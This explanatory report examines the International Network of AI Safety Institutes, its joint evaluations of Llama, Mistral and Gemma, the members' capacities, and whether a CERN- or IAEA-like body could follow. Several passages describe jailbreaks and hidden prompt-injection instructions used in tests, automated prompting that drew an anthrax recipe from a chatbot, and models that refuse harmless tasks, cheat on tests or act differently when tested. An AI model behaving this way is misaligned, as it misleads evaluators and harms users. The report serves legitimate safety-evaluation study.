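# Can the network of national AI safety institutes be a model for a European or international AI safety body?

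## What the institutes, the Network, CERN and the IAEA are

An AI safety institute is a public office that studies and tests the most advanced artificial intelligence systems for a government. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments followed. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Commission brought their offices together in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share methods and run some joint tests. The Network is loosely organised, and people disagree about whether it could be a model for a larger European or international body. Some want to build on it. Others prefer a shared laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre, or an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and still others see no need for a new body.

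The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The EU's counterpart is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. In this report, "institute" means any of the offices, and "the Network" means the group under either name.

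### What an institute does

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the British institute, sets out three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to research AI safety, and to pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The central function is evaluation, which means structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and other barriers that the developer builds in against misuse. Developers run such tests themselves, but the government argued for a public tester because outsiders could not verify the companies' results, developers followed no common standard of quality, and tests touching on national security require secret knowledge that only a state has. Institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at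 or near the highest level of capability at the time.

In a fairly ordinary case from the autumn of 2024, the British and American institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released on 22 October.

Much of the work in an evaluation comes before the model arrives. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that the institute designs, reviews and approves its experiments in advance, together with a draft of the report, because a developer about to release a model leaves it little time. The developer then grants pre-release access, which is permission for an institute to test a model before its release. Anthropic did so for a limited period. The British institute still obtains models under voluntary agreements of this kind, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test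 latest AI models, minister says* in October 2026.

Thorough testing requires more than sending the model questions. The AI Security Institute also wants a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, the means to switch other safeguards on and off, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular kind of task). When the model refuses a request, testers learn little about what it could do for a user who has found a way round the refusal.

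The two institutes set Claude tasks in biology, cyber security and software development, and they tested its safeguards separately. Some tasks were questions with known answers. In others, Claude worked as an agent in a virtual environment with software tools until it finished the task or reached the maximum number of steps. A scientific expert also examined the model at work, and machine learning experts tried to provoke forbidden answers with adversarial prompts, or "jailbreaks". Another model graded most of the question-and-answer tests, and a person who knew the correct answers checked the grades. To put the scores in context, the testers compared Claude with its predecessor and two OpenAI models.

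The scores appear in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that houses the US institute. The US institute found that Claude solved 32.5 per cent of 40 publicly available hacking challenges, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model, a difference of one challenge. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately written. Claude solved 36 per cent of the challenges at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, against 29 per cent for the best comparison model. NIST warned that small differences might lie within the margin of error.

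On multiple-choice questions about biology research, Claude performed about as well as the comparison models and usually well below human experts. When the American team gave it bioinformatics software, its scores rose, sometimes above those of the experts. Evaluation results therefore depend a good deal on how the testers equip the model, which makes it harder for institutes in different countries to compare them. Both teams routinely got round the model's safeguards with jailbreaks.

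The institutes reported to Anthropic before the release and published a summary four weeks after it, on 19 November. The British institute withheld its findings on biology. The AI Security Institute has explained elsewhere that its results often contain sensitive material, and that they are valuable to governments as evidence for deciding whether and how to intervene. A quick round of automated testing takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, while a deep examination by human experts can take several weeks. The 2024 scores are now only of historical interest because models have improved greatly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests, including earlier and later ones.

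The decision to release Claude was Anthropic's, whatever the testers had found. The British government had said at the outset that its institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. The AI Safety Institute (2024) repeated this when it set out its approach to evaluations, and added that it did not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found the same pattern in Britain, the United States and Japan: a technical government office with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. They thought official status probably still helped these offices obtain models, because a company that refuses a voluntary request may expect to be compelled later. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

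The EU AI Office is the exception because it has legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. It tests models and represents the EU in the Network, but it also supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act.

### How the Network came about

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in April 2023 to work on the most advanced AI models. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* dates the institute's launch to 2 November 2023, the second day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, north of London. That day, several countries and the leading AI companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. The US announced its own institute the same month. Japan set up an institute in February 2024, the EU opened its AI Office early that year, and Singapore gave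 the role to an existing research centre.

The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, traces the institutes' cooperation to two bilateral agreements, one of April 2024 between the EU AI Office and the American institute on tools for evaluating models, and a memorandum between the American and British institutes. At the next summit, in Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) on 21 May 2024, in which they announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They also listed things they might do together, such as exchanging evaluations, sharing information about models and monitoring incidents, but took on no obligations. Gina Raimondo, then US secretary of commerce, launched the Network at the same summit, according to the Center for Strategic and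 International Studies (CSIS) in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten founding members were the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Commission, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya, the only African member. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not become members, while Kenya became one without having signed. Members do not seem to have needed a working institute. A month earlier, Araujo and colleagues had counted seven jurisdictions with a body of this type, and Australia, Kenya and South Korea were not among them. TIME, reporting from the meeting, called China's absence notable.

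In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) the members describe the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". They chose four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with the most relevant results shared among members;
- testing, where they would develop common good practice and might run joint tests;
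- guidance, meaning shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret test results;
- inclusion, by which they meant giving countries in all regions and at all levels of development information and technical tools.

The members added "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" to each of the four. The statement provides for no budget, secretariat or voting rule, and it does not require members to share anything. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (November 2024), the American institute would be the first chair, and the members would discuss structure, governance and the frequency of meetings in San Francisco. The fact sheet also lists more than 11 million dollars for research on AI-generated content, but this money came from separate pledges by governments, foundations and an industry-backed fund, not from a common budget.

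The Network had already run one joint test, in which several institutes evaluated the same model with an agreed method to compare results. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led it. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta, on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, where a model invents things that are not in the text it was given. The main lesson was that small differences in procedure affected the results. Meta had released Llama for anyone to download some months before, so the institutes did not need pre-release access. The Claude evaluation did require such access, but two institutes ran it together, outside the joint exercise.

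### CERN and the IAEA

Twelve European states founded CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, in 1954. It does fundamental research in particle physics, which depends on accelerators that few countries could afford alone. It builds and runs these accelerators near Geneva, on the Franco-Swiss border. CERN has about 25 member states, nearly all of them European, and scientists from many other countries work there. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, is among those who cite CERN as a precedent. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she writes that CERN has proved over seven decades that nations can choose shared scientific infrastructure over competition.

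The IAEA was founded in 1957 and is based in Vienna. Its tasks are to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to ensure that the help it gives is not used for military purposes. It carries out the second task through safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether nuclear material is being diverted to weapons (the term is unrelated to the safeguards of an AI model). About 180 states are members, including rivals such as the United States, Russia and China, whereas the Network includes the United States but not Russia or China.

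### Three jobs and one question

These bodies do different kinds of work, which much of the debate about AI conflates. CERN does joint research, in which states pool money, staff and equipment to discover or build something. Its members have to agree on a programme and on who pays, but no company has to give them access. In joint evaluation, several offices test the same model and compare their findings, as the Network did with Llama. They need a common method and a model to test, and they produce information that nobody is obliged to act on.

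Verification means that an outside body checks whether a state or company is doing what it agreed to do. It requires an agreement specific enough to break and, when a party is unwilling, the power to inspect. For example, if a company promised to keep a new model disconnected from the internet during testing, someone would have to inspect its computers to check, because questioning the model could not settle whether the company had kept its promise.

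RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts behind the phrase "CERN for AI" and finds no consistent view of what form such an organisation should take or what it should be for. Recent calls for oversight also mix different jobs, such as setting standards and verifying compliance. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee standards for containing advanced AI systems with hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious security incidents, according to the news agency Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They also wanted developers to keep frontier models cut off from external networks at first, under independent oversight. Technical offices with no legal powers could draft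 the standards, but checking whether a developer had really cut off its model would be verification. A few days before the scientists' call, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. If that is true, the case for a new body is weaker, at least in Europe.

Whether the Network can be a model therefore depends on the new body's job, which could be research, evaluation or verification, and on what it would copy. It could copy the organisation, in which national offices keep their own staff and mandates and meet under a chair. It could copy the shared methods for setting tasks and scoring answers, which an inspectorate could also use as one of its tools. It could also copy the funding, in which each government pays for its own office and makes pledges for particular projects. The Network as founded in 2024 has little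 authority to copy, because its members share results only by consent and, where a model is still unreleased, the company that owns it must also consent.

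## What the Network has achieved since 2024

### How the members organise the work

The Network is still as loosely organised as when it was founded. It has a coordinator, meetings and shared projects, but its announcements still mention no budget, secretariat, staff or binding rules. The United States was the first chair, and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the coordinator's role as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI, and mentions no money or powers attached to it.

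The work therefore depends on what each member is willing to contribute. The report on the largest joint test so far, in 2025, lists 70 contributors from nine members. Members also divide responsibility by subject. For example, Singapore co-leads a Testing and Evaluation Track, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. The pledges made at the launch for research on AI-generated content included 3.8 million dollars from the US Agency for International Development, MeriTalk reported.

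After the founding meeting in San Francisco, the members met in San Diego in December 2025 and in Seoul in the summer of 2026, both times alongside a major machine-learning conference. They also planned to meet at the India AI Impact Summit in early 2026. The meetings seem to have no fixed timetable. Technical staff keep in closer contact during tests, and they met weekly during the first one.

### One model, three scores

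The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran that first test, the pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, in October and November 2024. They used three benchmarks (fixed, public sets of test questions): GSM8K (school mathematics problems), SQuAD2.0 (questions about a text, some of which the text does not answer) and MMMLU (general knowledge in fourteen languages). The members knew that the first two were probably "saturated", meaning that good models all score too high for the benchmark to separate them. They accepted this because they were more interested in comparing the testers than in learning about Llama.

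The mathematics test shows that two institutes can get different scores for the same model. All three institutes gave the model eight solved examples before each problem and had it reason step by step. The Americans and the Singaporeans even used the same eight examples. Singapore at first found that Llama solved 89.9 per cent of the problems, against 96.4 per cent in the American results (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two settings, the rule the software used to pick the final answer out of the model's text and the limit on how much text the model could produce. A correct solution can be marked wrong if the software looks for the answer in the wrong form, and a model with too low a limit runs out of space before it gives its answer. After the correction, Singapore's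 score rose to 96.2 per cent.

| Institute | GSM8K, per cent correct | How the institute prompted the model on SQuAD2.0 | SQuAD2.0, F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

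The reading test produced a larger gap that no debugging could remove. Its F1 score combines precision P (the share of the words in the model's answer that are right) with recall R (the share of the words in the reference answer that the model found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "French army" and the model writes "French army under Napoleon", precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67. Extra words therefore lower the score even when the answer is correct. The American team spent extra time on its instructions and had the model reason before answering, and it scored 9.4 points higher than the British team. Because the Americans made both changes at once, the result does not show which of them helped.

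The British score describes what a user gets with a simple question, while the American score is closer to what the model can do with careful handling, so the difference did not come from a mistake. But if a law required action whenever a model scored above 80, Llama would have triggered it in the American test and not in the British or Singaporean ones. The pilot's most useful lesson is probably that any body that wants to attach consequences to evaluations would have to settle such testing choices beforehand.

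Only the American institute ran the third benchmark. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the solved examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have lowered the scores in the other languages. The members concluded that they needed native speakers, and the Network had many.

### Testing in ten languages

The second joint test, which the Network announced in February 2025, had a part on language and a part on cyber security. Singapore and Japan led the language part. They wanted to know whether a model's safeguards hold when the user does not write in English, and whether another language model can grade the answers reliably. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

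The institutes tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2. They tested them in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts, of which 251 were jailbreaks, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes added more than 6,000 translated prompts, though some languages received only part of the set. Singapore ran the tests on its own platform. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning that it was relevant and didn't help anyone do harm. People at the institutes then checked the answers in their own languages. If they disagreed with the model, their verdict counted.

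On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The report does not identify which model got which score, so a buyer could not use the figures to choose between them. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English, with results within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones, but on privacy English did worse. Jailbreaks were the most likely to produce unacceptable answers. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of them.

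The findings about the automatic judge matter more for cheap, large-scale testing. The judge disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu (15.0 per cent). Often a model gave a warning and then the harmful help anyway, and the judge credited the warning. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and recommended legal advice. The judge passed this answer, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

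Translation caused a different problem. The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese and Farsi, found that some prompts no longer tested what they were meant to under Canadian law. One involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired in 2016. A shared test has to allow for such differences, because a prompt that invites a breach of the law in one country may be lawful in another.

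Vij and colleagues treat their scores as indicative only. Most languages had few reviewers, and the results come from a single run in each language.

Britain led the cyber security part, in which the institutes tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and on a benchmark that the French institute had developed for its own use. Japan and South Korea translated the material to see whether the model's hacking skills changed with the language. The British team ran each task ten times, for a total of 800 samples on Cybench and 130,000 on the French benchmark. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives lessons from this part but no scores. The main lesson was that agreeing on the prompts at the outset, which the members had not done in the pilot, saved a good deal of time later.

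### Testing agents

In July 2025 the Network published a third test, this time of models working as agents with software tools. Nine members took part, not including the United States. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test as the largest exercise the members had run to date.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The team tested two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, which now included Hindi but no longer Cantonese or Malay. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not really send money or emails. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a false passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or website the agent opened contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money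 to a stranger. In a third group the request was also innocent, but a careless agent could do harm in carrying it out, for example by publishing a list of messages without removing a password from one of them.

The larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. In the multilingual test, by contrast, most answers had been acceptable. Seah and colleagues took this as a sign that safety is harder to achieve in agents, but warned that the two tests used different models and tasks. Some failures had little to do with danger. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request or, in the third group, if it could not use the tools. Agents could not carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English.

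Weak ability could also make an agent look safe. In tests that used hidden instructions to hijack innocent tasks, the smaller model in particular did better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which analysed the Farsi results, thought this was because the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. It expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. If the team is right, a weak model's good safety score is little evidence that its successor will be safe, and institutes will have to repeat their tests with each new generation.

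This time the institutes used two judge models. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judge models were usually more lenient than the human reviewers, though not in Mandarin.

Britain again led the cyber security part. The British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, which has 79 easier tasks. They made ten attempts at each task and then varied one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on the results, and most of the changes in settings made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the text limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (word fragments) produced almost no additional successes.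 One model did worse when the testers raised the "temperature", which controls how random its output is.

The teams also found faults in the tests themselves. One Intercode task referred to a file by the wrong name, and this alone caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Signs of such technical faults appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's, so the scores may understate what the models could do. On about half of the Intercode tasks, a model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single run could easily have misled the testers.

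### Who ran the tests and who translated

The members did not play equal roles in these joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did, based on the published reports. Singapore and the United Kingdom had leading roles in all three tests, and the United States and Japan in one each. The leading institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in the agent test.

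Kenya and Canada are the only members with no record of running a model, but Kenya's role has grown. Its staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili in the second test, and in the third they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran these tasks and scored them using its own method. Adan and colleagues see this as a lack of control, because an institute that cannot run a test cannot repeat it or decide what to test next.

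The reports may cover the leaders more fully than the others, and they do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Canada is rich, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation for the two countries' smaller roles. If a future international body copied the Network's way of working, a few well-equipped institutes would probably do most of the testing, and the other members would have to trust their results.

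Adan and colleagues found no joint test published after July 2025. The Network has since worked mainly on written guidance.

### A new name and a new coordinator

The members confirmed the new name at their San Diego meeting, and the British government announced it on 9 December 2025. The government said that it reflected the group's changing priorities and that the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology. It also linked the work to public trust, without which people would be slow to adopt AI. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that Britain's task as coordinator was to make trust "the foundation of progress".

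The American institute hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026) reported that a preliminary consensus on automated evaluation emerged there, and that it reflected many of the institute's efforts. The United States had missed the agent test a few months earlier, so its active part in San Diego was a gain for the other members. However, NIST also said that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

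In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published a list of what the members agreed on and what remained open. For instance, they agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, including the software around a model, but had not settled how to do it.

### The guidance of July 2026

The Network completed its first best-practice document in time for the Seoul meeting. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is a manual of about twenty pages for third-party evaluators, the outside firms and organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers tests that software can run and grade, mainly existing tests of what a model can do.

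Evaluators should begin with the reason for the test, because a buyer comparing two products needs something different from a government worried about hacking. They should then define exactly what they want to measure and check that the benchmark measures it. They should also look out for benchmarks that are saturated or whose questions the model may have seen in training.

To make results comparable, the Network says that testers should always score every model with the same criteria and the same graders, but they can vary the prompts and settings depending on what they want to measure. If they want to compare how two models respond to a particular prompt, they must keep that prompt fixed. If they want to compare what each model can do at its best, they may need a different prompt for each, because a badly chosen one reveals little about a model's ability. This distinction would have helped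 the testers in 2024. It can explain why the three institutes' scores on the reading test differed, provided that each institute states its aim.

Bringing out a model's ability in this way is called capability elicitation. It carries a risk, because an evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score is high may end up with a prompt that works only on those questions. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups:

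- two to five questions for first experiments;
- 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting prompts and settings;
- 20 to 30 per cent for the final score, which the evaluator should not look at until the adjustments are finished.

With a benchmark of 200 questions, for example, an evaluator might experiment on four, adjust the prompts on 146 and report the result on the remaining 50. The percentages are only a starting point, and with a very large benchmark the middle group can be smaller. Evaluators should also record every change they make and its effect.

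The Network advises evaluators to start small when running a test, repeat questions, and keep a full record of the model's inputs and outputs. They should also record the model's version and provider, since the same model may give different results with different providers. If a model grades the answers, people should check a sample of its grades, which is sound advice after the disagreements of 2025. The Network also warns about models that cheat, for instance by looking up answers online, and models that behave differently when they detect a test.

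Most of this is good scientific practice, and much of it was already available. The Network builds on a draft by NIST and refers the reader to it at almost every step. None of the 27 items in the bibliography reports on the joint tests, although several of the lessons are the same as those from the tests.

Members published shorter papers on some of the open questions, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three of them. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a complete AI system in realistic conditions. It recommended using a combination of fixed rules, judge models and human reviewers to measure both the result and how the system reaches it.

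The Canadian institute argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation, above all its purpose and method, so that others can trust and compare the results. It made an exception for material that could help an attacker, such as questions about weapons or successful jailbreaks. Publishing test questions can also spoil them, since developers may then train on them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists the EU AI Office's safety unit as another contributor to the series.

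The French institute, INESIA, wrote guidance for evaluators with little money or time. It advises them to ask first what decision their work will inform and which results would change that decision. They can then start with quick tests and investigate further only if these find something. This partly fills a gap in the main guidance, which doesn't say what such evaluators should prioritize.

### Retreat or common ground?

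The Network's name now has "measurement", "evaluation" and "science" in place of "safety". MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported the change, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* noted that Britain's institute had earlier replaced "safety" with "security". The American institute had also dropped the word. In their 2024 mission statement, the members wanted to suggest solutions to the risks of AI "in order to minimize harm". In their 2026 guidance, they write mostly about trust and adoption, and leave out tests of safeguards, tests of agents, and tests of how a model is inclined to behave. Readers concerned about catastrophic risks would want all of these tests, and could fairly call the change a retreat.

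On the other reading, the members have concentrated on what they can all support. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable methods. Governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to score a model's answers. The Network also risked losing members. Within days of the launch, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) had pointed to doubts about the American institute's future.

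The second reading fits the work better. The members had said that their first test was about method, not safety results, and the tests of 2025 had the same emphasis, so the new name describes what they were already doing. They gave up an ambition more than an activity, but that still matters to anyone who hopes the Network will become an authority on risk. A group that only measures can tell governments how dangerous a model seems to be, but leaves them to decide how much danger to accept.

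### The record against the mission statement

The members have done most in testing, one of the four areas they chose in 2024. They ran three joint tests in the first eight months or so and have produced a common manual. They also spoke in 2024 of sharing results from their national evaluations, but they have much less to show for that. NIST reported that the American and British institutes worked as a pair to examine OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024 and gave their findings to OpenAI. The Network itself has published nothing comparable on an unreleased model.

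The joint reports are a real contribution to research, especially their evidence about judge models in languages other than English. It is harder to say whether the money pledged for work on AI-generated content led to useful results.

Guidance is the weakest area. The one example of guidance the members gave in 2024 was a shared approach to interpreting test results, but the 2026 manual expressly excludes interpretation. It also does not explain how evaluators should build their own tests. After the Seoul meeting, the members intended to write more guidance, especially on agents. They need it because their only joint test of agents is now more than a year old, and the models have changed a great deal.

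The Network's tests have given some attention to speakers of Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, who would hardly have received it from an American or British institute working alone. The test material in these languages is open to anyone. But the Network still has only its ten founding members, and it has tested models in Hindi and Telugu without an Indian institute.

A few signs suggest that others read the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, links to the report on the multilingual test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites the agent test. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) introduced the manual to local evaluators,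 but Australia is a member and helped to write it. So far no developer seems to have said publicly that it changed a model because of a joint test, and no government seems to have said that it based a decision on one. The members could hardly expect this, since they presented the tests as trials of method, and the manual came out only in July 2026.

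## How the national institutes compare

The members played unequal roles in the joint tests partly because their offices are of very different kinds. The British institute is a research organisation with a large budget. The American one is a small unit in a standards agency, the EU's is a regulator, and those of France and Japan mainly coordinate other bodies. A plan for a common body has to start from what each office can do.

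### The ten members side by side

Some of the figures in the table are two or more years old, so each carries its date. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Member | Institute and parent body | Legal mandate | Budget | Staff | Published output | Tests models before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute; Cabinet Office | Research and testing, no regulatory powers | £66 million a year (June 2026) | More than 100 technical staff (June 2026) | Evaluations, methods, open-source software, grants | Yes, under voluntary agreements |
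| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence; NIST, in the Commerce Department | Testing and voluntary standards; no statute of its own (July 2026) | $10 million (fiscal year 2026) | About a dozen (2024) | Evaluations of named models, technical guidance | Yes, under voluntary agreements |
| European Union | EU AI Office; European Commission | Regulator under the EU AI Act | €46.5 million to set up (2024 study) | — | Codes of practice, joint tests | — |
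| Japan | AI Safety Institute; Information-technology Promotion Agency | Coordination and guidance, no regulatory powers (2024) | Unclear (2024) | — | Guidance, joint tests | — |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute; Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | — | C$50 million in total (2024) | — | Guidance on reporting evaluations, joint tests | — |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, acting as AI Safety Institute; Nanyang Technological University | — | $37 million to set up (2022); later funding unclear | — | Joint tests, guidance on testing whole systems | — |
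| France | INESIA; prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Links existing bodies | Unclear (2024) | — | Guidance for evaluators with few resources, a hacking benchmark | — |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute; Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | — | — | — | Joint tests | — |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, opened in 2026; Department of Industry, Science and Resources | — | — | — | Joint tests, introduction to the Network's manual | — |
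| Kenya | — | — | — | — | Test tasks and reviews in Kiswahili | — |

The British budget and staff figures come from the AI Security Institute itself, and the American budget from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues collected the figures for Canada, the EU and Singapore, mostly from another survey.

These budgets are hard to compare because only the British and American figures are for a single year. Canada's is a total, and the sums for the EU and Singapore are start-up money. Singapore provided its funding in 2022, two years before the centre took on the role of an institute. Staff numbers are not much easier to compare, as even the counts for Britain differ. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole institute at roughly 100 employees, whereas the institute counts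 more than 100 technical staff alone.

The institutes differ most in the last column. Britain and the United States have a clear record of testing models before release, and the others may be far behind. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star.

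### The first wave

In an October 2024 study, Araujo and colleagues grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" because the Bletchley summit shaped all three. The institutes' evaluations supported research, standards and cooperation. In research, the institutes tried to give testing a scientific basis, mostly through experiments. In standards, they tried to influence how companies and other organisations work. Japan and the United States took a light approach, developing common procedures, while the EU could write standards that feed into regulation. To support cooperation, the institutes linked governments, companies and researchers at home and abroad.

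The other offices fitted this description less well. The EU AI Office had a much broader and stronger mandate, and too little information was available about Singapore and Canada. France put more weight on innovation, and Araujo and colleagues thought it might begin a second wave of institutes that would promote the benefits of AI alongside safety, which could appeal to developing countries. The clearest shift of this kind has since come from a first-wave institute, that of the United States, so the original type was less stable than it looked in the study, which offered only a simplified snapshot.

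Araujo and colleagues also collected criticisms of the first wave. One was that the institutes specialised too narrowly and might neglect fairness, bias or national competitiveness. The British government has since made the narrow focus official policy, while the American institute has taken on competitiveness as a task. Another was that institutes might duplicate the work of standards bodies. The United States largely avoids this because its institute is part of one.

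Critics also worried that closeness to industry might affect the institutes' impartiality. The British institute recruits from OpenAI and Google, among others, and its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic who sold his shares after he joined. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the US institute more money and support. None of this proves bias, but an institute that needs voluntary access to models and staff who understand them can hardly avoid close ties with the companies. A common body would face the same difficulty, under scrutiny from more governments.

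### Britain's research institute

The British government gave its institute £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, enough for three to four years at £66 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October 2026, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reported the same sum in the Budget. The period this covers is unclear, but over three years it would add £40 million a year. The institute also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion.

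Pay is still a constraint. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The Star reported that many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Some described the job as a "tour of duty". The institute depends on people who will accept lower pay for a few years. Its leadership has also changed. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in June 2026, but by September the Greek news site Reporter.gr was naming Henry de Zoete as the institute's head.

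A New York Times article republished by The Star described how four of the institute's experts tried to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It refused their direct requests, but they then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

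The renamed AI Security Institute studies more than misuse. Its listed research areas also include alignment (whether AI systems behave as people intend), control (how to oversee systems that may not) and autonomy, which includes whether a system could copy itself without permission. Other staff study how AI influences people's views.

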